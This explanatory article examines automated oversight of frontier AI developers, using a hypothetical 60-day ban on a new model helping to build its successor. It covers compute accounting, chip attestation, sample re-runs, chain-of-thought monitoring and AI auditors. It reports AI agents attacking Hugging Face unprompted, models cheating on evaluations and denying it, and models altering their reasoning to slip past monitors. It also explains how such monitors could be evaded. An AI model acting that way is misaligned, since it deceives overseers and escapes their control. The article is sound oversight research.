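# Automated institutional oversight of AI development, and whether it can be verified in advance

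## What automated oversight of AI development means and why it is proposed

Automated institutional oversight of AI development is the supervision of AI developers by a public or publicly authorised body that uses software for some of the monitoring, judging or enforcing. The body could be a national regulator, a government-licensed auditor, or an inspectorate that several states set up by treaty. It would mainly supervise frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The software could be as simple as a counter that records how much computation a chip has done, or as complicated as an AI system that reviews a laboratory's research records and reports any apparent rule violations. So far, automated oversight exists mostly as proposals.

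Developers already use software to monitor their own AI systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step) doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform, according to company figures reported in Raj's *AI is now building AI*. A monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. This oversight is automated but not institutional, because Anthropic runs the monitors and receives the 50 cases, and outsiders know the figures because Anthropic published them.

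Compliance software is different again, because it helps a company fill in a regulator's forms but gives the regulator no new way to check whether the forms are true. The policy writer Dean Ball describes this gap in his 2026 essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to document how they assess catastrophic risks and any safeguards they use, but neither law has a mechanism for checking proactively that developers do what their documents describe. Ball compares this to requiring Walmart to publish its income without an auditor ever looking at its books.

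Oversight software can do more or less of the regulator's work. There are roughly four degrees:

- Software assists an official. It searches, sorts and summarises records, and the official draws the conclusions.
- Software recommends. It produces a finding and a suggested response, and nothing happens until an official adopts them.
- Software decides subject to veto. Its decision takes effect after a set time unless an official cancels it.
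- Software decides and enforces. The consequence follows at once, and officials can only reverse it afterwards.

The difference between recommending and deciding matters in practice when the official does nothing. If an overworked official ignores a recommendation, the developer carries on, whereas an order awaiting a veto takes effect if the official ignores it. Letting the software decide rather than recommend therefore changes who benefits from delay, even if the software and the official stay the same.

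### The parts of the system

To see what such a system has to contain, suppose that a country sets up an agency to enforce one rule: for the first 60 days after a new frontier model finishes training, its developer may not use it to develop the model's successor. Safety research is exempt. The rule is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. The waiting period gives people time to examine each model before it helps to build the next one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a similar proposal by Lifland and colleagues for a mandatory lag before a developer may use a model for AI research and development.

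The agency first needs evidence of when training ended, where copies of the model are running, and what work those copies are doing. Some of this might come from data centres' records of compute (the processing used to train or run AI models, counted in arithmetic operations). The rest would have to come from the developer's internal records, such as job logs, code changes, and experiment plans. If the agency sees three of a developer's data centres but doesn't know about a fourth, it can miss a violation there even if its information about the other three is entirely accurate.

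Judgement means deciding from the evidence whether a violation occurred. Most of the difficulty comes from the safety exemption. Suppose the logs show the new model rewriting the code that trains other models. That could be an experiment on making models follow instructions more reliably, which the developer would call safety research, but the same code may also make the successor more useful. The agency's software or staff must decide whether the exemption covers such work. They can err by leaving a real violation unflagged (a miss) or by flagging permitted conduct (a false alarm).

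The trigger is a rule, set in advance, that attaches a consequence to a finding. Under the agency's trigger, a confirmed violation might restart the 60 days, or a developer who refuses access to its logs might lose permission to run the model internally. Without a trigger, the parties would have to negotiate what to do after every finding. Enforcement then carries out the consequence through a fine, a court order, a suspended licence or, in the more ambitious proposals, a technical cut-off of the compute.

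Human authority is the power people keep to write and change the 60-day rule, hear the developer's appeal, and switch the system off. The agency could automate each part of the oversight to a different degree. For example, software might collect all the evidence and recommend findings, while only a named official could order a halt.

### The argument from speed

The main reason for using software in oversight is that AI development has begun to move faster than people can follow. Bodkin and colleagues cite self-reported figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI now writes 75% or more of their new code. The most detailed account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, which reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code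 per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines and not their value. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

Anthropic has also tried to measure AI's role in the parts of research beyond code. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, on which 0 means no AI involvement and 5 means that AI works with no human in the loop. At level 4 the AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Raj reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, but did not work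 fully autonomously in any measured area. These figures are again self-reported, and outsiders cannot inspect the internal work records, including Slack messages, that Anthropic used to build the index. An increase this large would be hard to explain by measurement error alone, but its exact size is less certain than the fact that there was an increase.

The reports are less clear about whether people can still check this output. Anthropic says human review will become the bottleneck if staff can't review code as quickly as Claude produces it, while The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that this shift had already happened. There is some independent evidence in Bodkin and colleagues' analysis of leading open-source AI projects, where output has grown while human reviewers write fewer comments per line of code, and far fewer on code from automated accounts.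 Comments per line are a crude measure of review, since a reviewer can read carefully and write nothing. Bodkin and colleagues also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore," and they want auditors to test whether staff understand the work they approve. Anthropic has responded to the volume of code by having an automated reviewer read each proposed change before it merges. In a retrospective test, the company found that such a reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

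An outside regulator is at a greater disadvantage than the developer's own staff. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the American and British government institutes at the time assessed models only before public release, and had no mechanism for tracking the models that companies use internally. The 60-day rule concerns that internal use. Clymer and colleagues call it "adaptation lag" when safety and governance measures fall behind quickly changing capabilities. Anthropic estimates that the length of task models can reliably complete doubles about every four months. If that trend held, a regulation that took two years to write would come into force after about six doublings, when models could handle tasks about 64 times as long as when drafting began.

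By September 2026, the head of Anthropic was making this argument himself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its next generation, and that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. His first remedy relies on people from outside the company, called embedded evaluators, who would have continuing, employee-like access to a developer. But in a company with tens of thousands of agents, these evaluators would have the same volume of records to review as everyone else there.

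Most of these figures measure volume, which is a stronger reason to automate some parts of oversight than others. No inspectorate could read what 30,000 agents produce, so software has to collect the evidence and do the first sorting. That doesn't mean software should also impose the penalty. Anthropic's monitors send about 50 cases a week to humans, which a small office could decide by hand. And if a developer breaks the 60-day rule on day 3 and the agency's software notices the same day, an official who takes a week to decide still preserves most of the waiting period. The case for software that decides and enforces also requires that a successor could become dangerous within days or hours. Clymer and colleagues take rapid self-improvement seriously, but they use one year as their example of "rapidly" and call their accounts of how it might happen speculative.

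### Earlier proposals

The argument from speed predates the figures. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, complained that regulatory agencies were too slow and unsophisticated to keep up with technology, and proposed automating almost everything they do. His AI Nanny would be a general AI system somewhat more intelligent than humans, connected to worldwide surveillance and in control of a large force of robots. It would prevent the development of technologies that threatened its task, and would hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Humans would have authority over it only through its goals, which included a strong inhibition against actions that most people would oppose if they knew of them, and a mandate to stay open to the suggestion that it had misread its instructions. A journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*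 (2012), also considered a Nanny that would permanently block the transition to vastly superhuman AI.

Goertzel's case depends on a Nanny being much easier to build than a superintelligence that reliably does good. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in building a safe superintelligence. Goertzel thought the hardest of those problems was keeping a system's goals stable while it radically rewrites itself, and the Nanny would be built not to rewrite itself in that way. But he conceded that there was no perfect way to specify its goals or to be sure that it would accept correction. The 60-day agency's software would have to do far less than Goertzel's Nanny, but a smaller version of the objection still applies if the software that judges the evidence is an AI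 system whose reasoning nobody at the agency can check.

In *Keeping AI Legal* (2016), Amitai Etzioni of George Washington University and Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, proposed narrower tools. They argued that auditors, inspectors and police cannot check AI programs unaided, because the programs keep learning after release and leave no record of their reasoning that a person could follow. They proposed using programs called "AI Guardians" to gather and judge the evidence. One would monitor whether a self-driving car's learning led it to break the law. Another would determine whether a bank's software had called in a cancer patient's loan because of illegally obtained medical data. A companion article, *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, added an enforcer for rare cases. If hackers repeatedly broke into a military contractor's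 computers and the contractor ignored the program's warnings, the program would alert the contractor's clients or suspend its clearance. People would have the final say over every Guardian and be able to switch it off.

The companion article also answers the worry that an overseer must be cleverer than whatever it oversees by pointing to the household circuit breaker, which works reliably though it is far simpler than the electrical system it protects. The comparison holds where the dangerous condition is a quantity that a device can measure, such as current. Total compute might come close to meeting that condition, so a cap on it might be enforced in a similar way. An agency that has to apply an exemption for "safety research" needs something more like a judge, because no device can measure whether work qualifies.

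In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) proposed that private regulators, licensed by governments, oversee AI. Governments would set outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several regulators. Each company would have to buy the services of one of them. The regulators would choose the methods, which *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later version of the proposal, describes as translating the government's outcomes into technical requirements. A regulator of self-driving cars might apply machine learning to the vehicles' data to detect risky behaviour, or develop technology to modify the cars' algorithms directly, which would automate enforcement as well. Governments would test each regulator's system before licensing it, audit the results afterwards, and suspend or revoke the licences of regulators that failed. Clark and Hadfield thought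 it almost certain that regulating AI would need AI, and that only a market would pay for its development. They admitted that the market might fail where only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI, because competing regulators would have too few customers, and frontier development is close to that case.

A more recent proposal from within the effective altruism movement is called AI-assisted governance. AI systems would monitor executives and officials for misconduct, support their decisions, and help hold organisations to standards that no human staff could meet, such as 99.99% reliability in refusing bribes. Governments would begin with strict rules and narrow permissions for AI developers, and relax them as the developers proved that they met the standards. This would give developers a reason to invent better oversight tools, which regulators and auditors could also adopt.

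The proposal addresses three objections. The first is that giving AI a role in governance makes an AI seizure of power more likely. The reply is that restricted systems can flag misconduct without holding executive power, and that sensitive actions could require authorisation from both a human and an AI. The second is that AI would make institutions too complicated for anyone to understand. According to the proposal, preventing this would take heavy investment in making the systems interpretable, but institutions should become more predictable overall, because they now depend so much on individual leaders whose biases nobody checks. The third is that people may become overconfident in flawed tools and stop paying attention. The reply is to be candid about the tools' limits, with some optimism that the benefits will outweigh the harm.

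The reply about restricted systems is the strongest, since anyone can check whether a program has the power to act. But it applies only to software that assists or recommends, not to software that decides. The reply about overconfidence rests mostly on hope. Telling officials that a tool has limits won't make them question it on a busy day, and a figure like 99.99% is a goal unsupported by measurements.

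### Knowing beforehand whether it works

Regulators usually learn from failure. After an air crash, investigators find the cause, the authority changes a rule, and later flights are safer. An agency that guards against rapid self-improvement may not be able to correct its mistakes in time. Suppose its software misreads the logs and the new model spends the 60 days working on its successor. By the time someone notices, the successor exists and may already be working on the next model, while the agency is still repairing software it designed for the earlier model. A false alarm could be just as final, because a wrongful halt in the first month could lead the legislature to abolish the system before the case it was built for arose.

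There may also be little time to prepare. Clymer and colleagues estimated that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, and they advised developers not to rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being instructed to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the whole internet. Both timelines are judgements, and either could be badly wrong. If they are roughly right, an agency that started work today would have to rely on its system before it had finished preparing it, and without a record of past emergencies to show that the system works.

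## Collecting evidence automatically: chips, data centres and research records

The 60-day agency needs evidence that is both true and complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, splits the task in a similar way. An inspector has to check the uses of compute that a party declares and rule out undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. Ruling out undeclared uses is harder, so proposals start with buildings, electricity and chips, which are hard to hide and give the agency a total to compare with the paperwork.

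### Sites, electricity and chips

A large data centre is visible from a satellite, and a meter on its supply records how much electricity it draws from moment to moment. The operator could falsify the reading by wiring some machines around the meter or running its own generators. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes meters that owners could add to existing hardware, and that would detect tampering and authenticate their own readings. But even an accurate reading doesn't show what the machines are computing, because a site that answers customers' questions can draw as much power as one that trains a new model.

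Chip records show who bought which chips, how many they bought, and where the chips are. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start counting at the factory. Smugglers and dishonest resellers could later make the count inaccurate, and a developer could rent chips in a country that doesn't report them. The count also measures only the chips' computing capacity, not how they were used.

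Knowing the capacity still lets the agency work out how soon a developer could finish a large training run. Suppose it counts 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of that speed:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days

A run of 10^26 operations would therefore occupy the whole site for almost five months. If the developer had another 20,000 chips at a site unknown to the agency and could use both sites together efficiently, the same run would take only 72 days.

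The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty based on such totals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24. The limit would therefore prevent large secret runs but not small ones.

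### Declarations and attestation

In a training-run declaration, a developer tells the authorities in advance how large a run will be and where and when it will take place. Under a scheme that the UN Scientific Advisory Board considers technologically feasible, the cloud provider would check that the developer had filed the declaration before granting access to large amounts of compute. The provider's records would then show which customer used how many chips for how long. A developer could understate the run or split it between providers, and a provider could falsify its records to keep a customer. Developers that own their data centres have no outside provider to check them. Even an accurate declaration covers only the training run, whereas the 60-day rule concerns what happens after it.

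Attestation is meant to replace the operator's word with a record that the operator can't alter unnoticed. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, where ordinary software can't read it, and issues a certificate linking the matching public key to that chip.
2. When the chip starts, it calculates a hash of its basic software. A hash is a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint, because changing any part of the software gives a different hash.
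3. While the chip works, its protected circuits count operations and record hashes of the programs it loads.
4. The agency sends a fresh random number. The chip adds it to the record and signs everything with the secret key, so the operator can't pass off last week's record as today's.
5. The agency, or an outside checker, uses the public key to test the signature. It then compares the software's hash with the approved version and looks for missing chips or gaps in the counts.

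A valid signature proves only that something with access to the key produced the record. A manufacturer could have built in a back door, or a government could open the chip and extract the key. The newest AI chips include confidential computing, which runs a program in a protected area and can attest to which program ran. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that this feature probably isn't secure against every state. A program's hash doesn't show what the program is for. A developer could use the same training script for a safety experiment and for the successor, and the hash would be identical.

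### Re-running a sample

An agency can also test a declaration by repeating some of the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a version in which the operator of a data centre sends a complete transcript of a training run, including the model's design, settings and data, to a second data centre that both sides trust.

The developer first submits hashes of snapshots of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), taken at regular points in the run. The inspector then chooses some of the segments between snapshots at random. For each one, the trusted data centre loads the snapshot from the start of the segment, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the next snapshot. If the developer trained on different data, the two should not match. The inspector chooses the segments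 after the hashes are submitted because a developer who knew the choice in advance could train as declared on those segments alone.

Sampling keeps the compute needed for this manageable. If a fraction f of the segments is false, and the inspector checks n segments at random from a long run, the chance of finding at least one false segment is about 1 − (1 − f)^n. When 5% are false, checking 60 gives a 95% chance. When 1% are false, the same 60 checks give a 45% chance, and the inspector needs about 300 to reach 95%. In a run of 10,000 equal segments, 300 checks would use 3% of the original compute.

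These figures hold only if a re-run always exposes a false segment, and it may not. Different chips can round numbers slightly differently, so the inspector has to accept small mismatches, and a cheater may be able to hide changes within that tolerance. Baker and colleagues also list detecting code and data designed to pass a partial re-run as an unsolved problem.

Re-running declared work can confirm that it took place, but can't rule out undeclared work. Baker and colleagues therefore combine it with compute accounting, which adds up the compute that the declared jobs needed and compares it with the total estimated from power meters and other sensors. If the declared jobs account for 70% of a site's capacity but the sensor estimate is 90%, the operator has to explain the other 20%. An operator could hide undeclared work by exaggerating how much compute its declared jobs needed, so inspectors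 also need good estimates of how efficiently each job could have run.

### Why compute totals don't reveal research on a successor

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the Scher and Thiergart report gives three goals for verification: finding the chips, confirming that they aren't doing large-scale training, and certifying tests of what models can do. An agency could achieve all three and still miss a violation of the 60-day rule, because the rule limits what one model works on, not how much compute a developer uses. A model uses compute in much the same way whether it is rewriting a customer's website or the training code for its successor.

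Some research also needs little compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations took less than eight H100s' worth of capacity to develop, or around 10^21 operations. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example perform about 4 × 10^25 operations in 60 days. If the developer diverted 1% of that to forbidden research, it could run about 400 experiments of 10^21 operations each, and the effect on the site's electricity use would be hard to tell from ordinary variation.

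Compute monitoring has some use here, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and Scher points out that researchers need far more compute to find out which. A developer could get around this by having the new model produce and test ideas on a small scale during the 60 days, then running the large tests on day 61, so that the compute records would show no violation.

Scher's paper catalogues 28 ways to verify limits on AI research under a treaty that would ban some of it. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against secret projects. For declared organisations, he prefers automated review of code and automated monitoring of models' inputs and outputs. He regards secret data centres as the hardest problem. They will become harder to deal with once AI can do the research itself, because a covert project will then need chips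 but won't have to recruit rare experts.

The 60-day agency supervises known companies, so it can demand records from inside them. It would need at least these:

- A model register, with the time training ended, a hash of the final weights, and the location of every copy. This starts the clock and identifies the model that the rule covers.
- Session logs for the new model, showing who or what started each session, the instructions, the commands the model ran, and its outputs.
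- A history of the successor's code and training data, showing which person or model produced each change, each batch of data, and any scores used in training.
- Job logs that link each experiment to the version of the code, the chips it used, and the session or employee that requested it.
- Research plans that the developer files before claiming the safety exemption, so that it can't invent the purpose afterwards.

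Companies already collect much of this evidence. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, by miclchen, describes an internal monitor, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, that covers about 99.9% of a developer's internal coding traffic. It receives each session's messages, commands, outputs and written reasoning within 30 minutes of the session's end. The remaining 0.1% comes mainly from unusual or local set-ups, where someone evading the rule would probably also work.

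The developer controls all of these records and could delete a session, give the new model an old model's name, or have an employee paste in code that the model wrote. One of Scher's options is a cryptographically signed ledger of a company's code, kept for later audit. Such a ledger makes entries difficult to change afterwards, but it does not prevent false entries. The agency could use attestation to look for missing sessions, by comparing the compute in the logs with the compute that the chips report. Scher thinks it would be fairly easy for companies to add AI research to the uses their existing monitors look for, but much harder to prove to outsiders that the monitoring covers everything. No log would show that an engineer had read the new model's suggestions and typed up the idea as his own.

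### What models write while they reason

Many models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language before they act. This text, called the chain of thought, is the only automatic record that bears directly on why a model acted. If the new model rewrites a script that filters training data, and its reasoning mentions raising the successor's coding scores, the agency has evidence of the model's purpose that no meter or job log could provide.

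The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studies how long such evidence will remain available. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports experiments in which monitors that read a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) outperformed those given only its actions. It finds frontier models generally, though not perfectly, monitorable, and longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. But researchers from several AI companies and institutes had already warned, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), that models might not remain this monitorable.

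Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight*, a report published in May 2026. They concluded that current oversight depends on properties of AI systems that are likely to erode unless someone intervenes, and identified more than twenty ways this could happen. Future models might reason in internal states that people can't read, or store their memories as numbers rather than text. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, an ability called evaluation awareness, and may behave differently during them. The experts disagreed on several points, including whether hidden reasoning will replace written reasoning and whether monitoring models' actions would be enough to prevent harm.

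In an accompanying post, Taylor (2026) called present oversight "pretty decent", but thought it might be on "easy-mode" compared with what is coming. The report summary in his post describes monitoring actions alone as a minimum that works where a harmful action is obviously incriminating. Editing training code isn't incriminating, because developers do it every day, so the 60-day rule would depend more on written reasoning than most rules do.

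By December there was evidence that the erosion had started. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported that in AISI's pre-release tests, many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier. It measured how well models solve problems without written reasoning, and how well they can control what their reasoning contains. Models that predicted text better before further training were better at solving problems without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over their reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but expects more intelligent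 models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, OpenAI tested whether its models could alter their reasoning when instructed to. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (word fragments), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning. These tests measure what a model can do, not how often it does so unprompted. OpenAI also reported that Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as Sol in a simulation of internal coding tasks. Astra may behave better, but if the flags depended partly on reading the models' reasoning, less readable reasoning could also have lowered the count.

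Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI put five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five cheated. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning, even though nobody had told them to hide it, and when asked about it they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. An agency could reasonably open an investigation because of an incriminating passage in a model's reasoning, but it shouldn't clear a developer because it found none. The developer could also edit the stored text or train the model to write harmless-looking reasoning.

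The agency would at least want to know when this evidence is about to become unreliable. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes that outside evaluators publish verified reports on the "opaque serial depth" of companies' most capable models, including internal prototypes. Opaque serial depth is roughly how long a chain of computation a model can carry out without putting anything into readable form. Evaluators could rely on staff interviews and a whistleblower channel, without needing to see the models' designs.

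### Assurance and secrecy

The records that would show whether a developer broke the rule are also the ones a competitor would most want to steal. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence and strategy publication, examines this conflict using a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute, and undeclared or unmonitored runs above that amount would be illegal. A joint technical body would compare tamper-evident records from laboratories and cloud companies with chip inventories, and ask for access if something looked wrong.

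To check that a run stayed below the limit, the monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, and how busy they are. The answers could also show how quickly a country can mobilise its compute and which sites do national-security work. Even a series of simple signed totals might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if the other side combined them with satellite images and hiring data. The other side could store the records and analyse them years later with better AI. Better analysis therefore makes the agreement easier to verify but also increases the risk of joining it, as inspections did in the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963.

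The article proposes a requirement called filterability. The system should use technical means to separate whether the inspected party is complying from all other information, and that party should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. The article describes it as conjecture whether this can work against a determined state. It also assumes that both governments want warning of each other's progress, but a country that expected a lasting advantage from its lead might not.

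Engineers have proposed several ways to provide this separation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, suggests installing single-purpose verification hardware in data centres, and building a separate data centre, verified by both sides, to run privacy-preserving computations. With confidential computing, the parties could agree on a checking program, run it on the secret records, and release only the result. The 60-day agency might learn that three sessions need investigation without receiving the rest of the developer's code. Scher proposes a similar limit for automated code review, though inspectors would still have to verify that the right program had reviewed all the code.

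These methods hide the contents of the records better than their timing. If the agency received results once a month instead of every day, the developer would reveal less about the pace of its work, but a violation could go unnoticed for about two weeks. Baker and colleagues would limit the intrusion by monitoring only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The agency can't use this limit, because the research it has to find may need only eight chips.

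### What exists and what is still a design

The techniques are at very different stages, and those closest to the 60-day rule's real subject are mostly under the developer's control.

| Technique | Stage | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of code, jobs and agents' actions | In use inside companies | Outsiders can't confirm that they are complete |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | In use | Newer models are becoming harder to monitor this way |
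| Declarations checked by cloud providers | Feasible with current technology | Developers may own their data centres |
| Confidential computing | Available in the newest chips | May not withstand a state |
| Re-running parts of a training run | Research prototype | Rounding differences and work designed to pass the check |
| Signed snapshots of weights from individual chips | Design, 1–5 years away according to Scher and Thiergart | Depends on secure chips |
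| Tamper-proof sensors and network taps for verification | Mostly designs | Engineers still have to build or adapt them, and to interpret the data |
| Neutral data centres and chips built for verification | Designs | Rival states would have to trust the hardware |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every implementation problem they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until there is much more research and testing. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but their success depends on people being willing to talk. Among experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the most optimistic estimated that verification hardware that rival states could rely on would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, and the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

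## AI auditors: turning records into findings

Session logs and code histories record what a model did, but somebody has to decide whether the developer broke the 60-day rule. The agency's staff couldn't read all the logs and histories, so the agency would use an automated auditor, an AI system that examines records, models or conduct and reports apparent violations.

### From a rule to a finding

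Before an auditor can apply the 60-day rule to a research job, someone has to break the rule into questions that the records can answer. For example:

1. Which model did the work, and is it in the model register?
2. Did the job run within 60 days of the end of that model's training?
3. Did the job change any code, data or scores that the developer uses to train a successor?
4. Did the developer file a safety research plan before the job began, and does the job match the plan?
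5. If the work serves safety but also makes the successor more capable, does the exemption still cover it?

Ordinary software can look up the model and the dates. Tracing a change into the successor's code is harder, but the answer is still a matter of fact. Comparing a job with a plan, or deciding how far the exemption extends, takes judgement, so the agency would use a language model for these tasks.

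The full record of a job may be too long for the auditor's model to read at once, so the auditor first searches for the relevant parts, such as the plan, the code change and the instructions that started the session. The model answers each question from this material, and the auditor issues a finding with its reasons. A finding might be that on day 12 the new model rewrote the filter for the successor's training data, although the plan covered only tests of whether models refuse dangerous requests. If the finding includes the log entries, an official can check it in minutes and the developer knows what to dispute.

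Researchers already use auditors of this kind to catch cheating in AI tests. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents build other agents, uses Claude Opus 4.6 to inspect the files from each trial. Its instructions list types of cheating, such as reading hidden files or killing the evaluation process to avoid a new score, and the records to open, with the agent's code marked as the most important. Claude must then decide whether the agent cheated. The benchmark's designers can be this specific because they know which files an honest agent has no reason to open. The 60-day agency would have no such list for "developing a successor", because the same edit can be permitted or forbidden depending on its purpose.

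*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) presents the most detailed general design. It divides the work between an Inspector, which diagnoses violations, and a Mechanic, which repairs them by editing the AI system's code, data or documents. The Inspector then checks the repair, and the two repeat the process until the Inspector finds no violations. If they get stuck in a loop, the surrounding software could take a more severe step, such as pausing the AI system.

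Marino and Lane set three conditions for the Inspector's evidence. It must cover everything relevant to the rule, be up to date, and be verifiable when it comes from someone the regulator doesn't trust. They call verifying such evidence an open problem. The Inspector's output must also identify which dataset breaks which provision, because a compliance score of 62% would be useless to the Mechanic. They consider passing a system that breaks the law worse than sending a lawful one for repair, so they prioritize avoiding missed violations.

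The regulator could run the Inspector while the developer keeps the Mechanic, so that outsiders can check the work without full access. Marino and Lane acknowledge that an Inspector with limited access may be unable to say exactly what is wrong. A Mechanic would also be of limited use for the 60-day rule, because it could remove forbidden code from the successor, but the developer's staff would still know what the new model had discovered. And a Mechanic that keeps changing a system until the Inspector approves may only turn the problem into one the Inspector can't detect, instead of fixing it.

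### What companies could automate themselves

Developers could use similar software to comply with rules. O’Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect future AI agents to run safety evaluations, search for vulnerabilities, monitor for incidents, write transparency reports and correspond with regulators, all of which people do at a computer. AI agents couldn't physically guard a data centre, and some tests need people by definition, such as those in which people try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour.

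Automation also can't shorten a required waiting period. O’Keefe and Frazier give the example of a rule that developers must wait six months before distributing a model's weights. Under the 60-day rule, software could file the research plans and keep the register, but the developer would still lose 60 days of the new model's work. The law professor Paul Ohm, whose essay O’Keefe and Frazier discuss, expects AI to bring the cost of compliance close to zero. They expect the remaining costs to be larger than he does, and suggest delaying some duties until compliance is cheap.

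They also suggest that a company's use of an approved compliance system could count as evidence that it obeyed the rule, unless the company gave the system incomplete information or manipulated it. The company's system could also query the regulator's system for guidance and receive an almost immediate answer, without any official reading the company's secrets unless a dispute arose. Under the 60-day rule, a developer could ask before starting a job whether the safety exemption covers it. This would prevent some honest mistakes, but it would also let a dishonest developer submit the same job under different descriptions until one passed. The agency would therefore have to keep the rejected requests and compare them with the work that followed.

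### How accurately auditors judge documents and logs

In *AIReg-Bench*, the closest test of legal judgement, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write 120 extracts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, some of which broke the European Union's AI Act. Three people with legal training and ten language models scored each extract from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to comply. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the median human score on all but 7 extracts.

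The human scores were a weak standard, however, because the experts agreed only moderately (0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). They gave one credit-scoring system scores of 1, 5 and 5. Some models were also too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini gave a higher score than the median expert on 54.2% of the extracts and a lower one on only 1.7%. When Marino and colleagues told another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical, its bias decreased but its other accuracy measures got worse. All the models judged what a document claimed about a system, and none had to check whether the claims were true.

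Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested whether auditors can check claims against research records in *DiscoveryAgent*, a system that uses AI agents to do scientific research and saves every query, result and version of the code in an organised record. They took 50 claims from one of the system's projects, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked an auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol to find the false ones. The auditor scored 0.965 on F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of real errors it flags). Its score fell to 0.268 when it was given only the final report.

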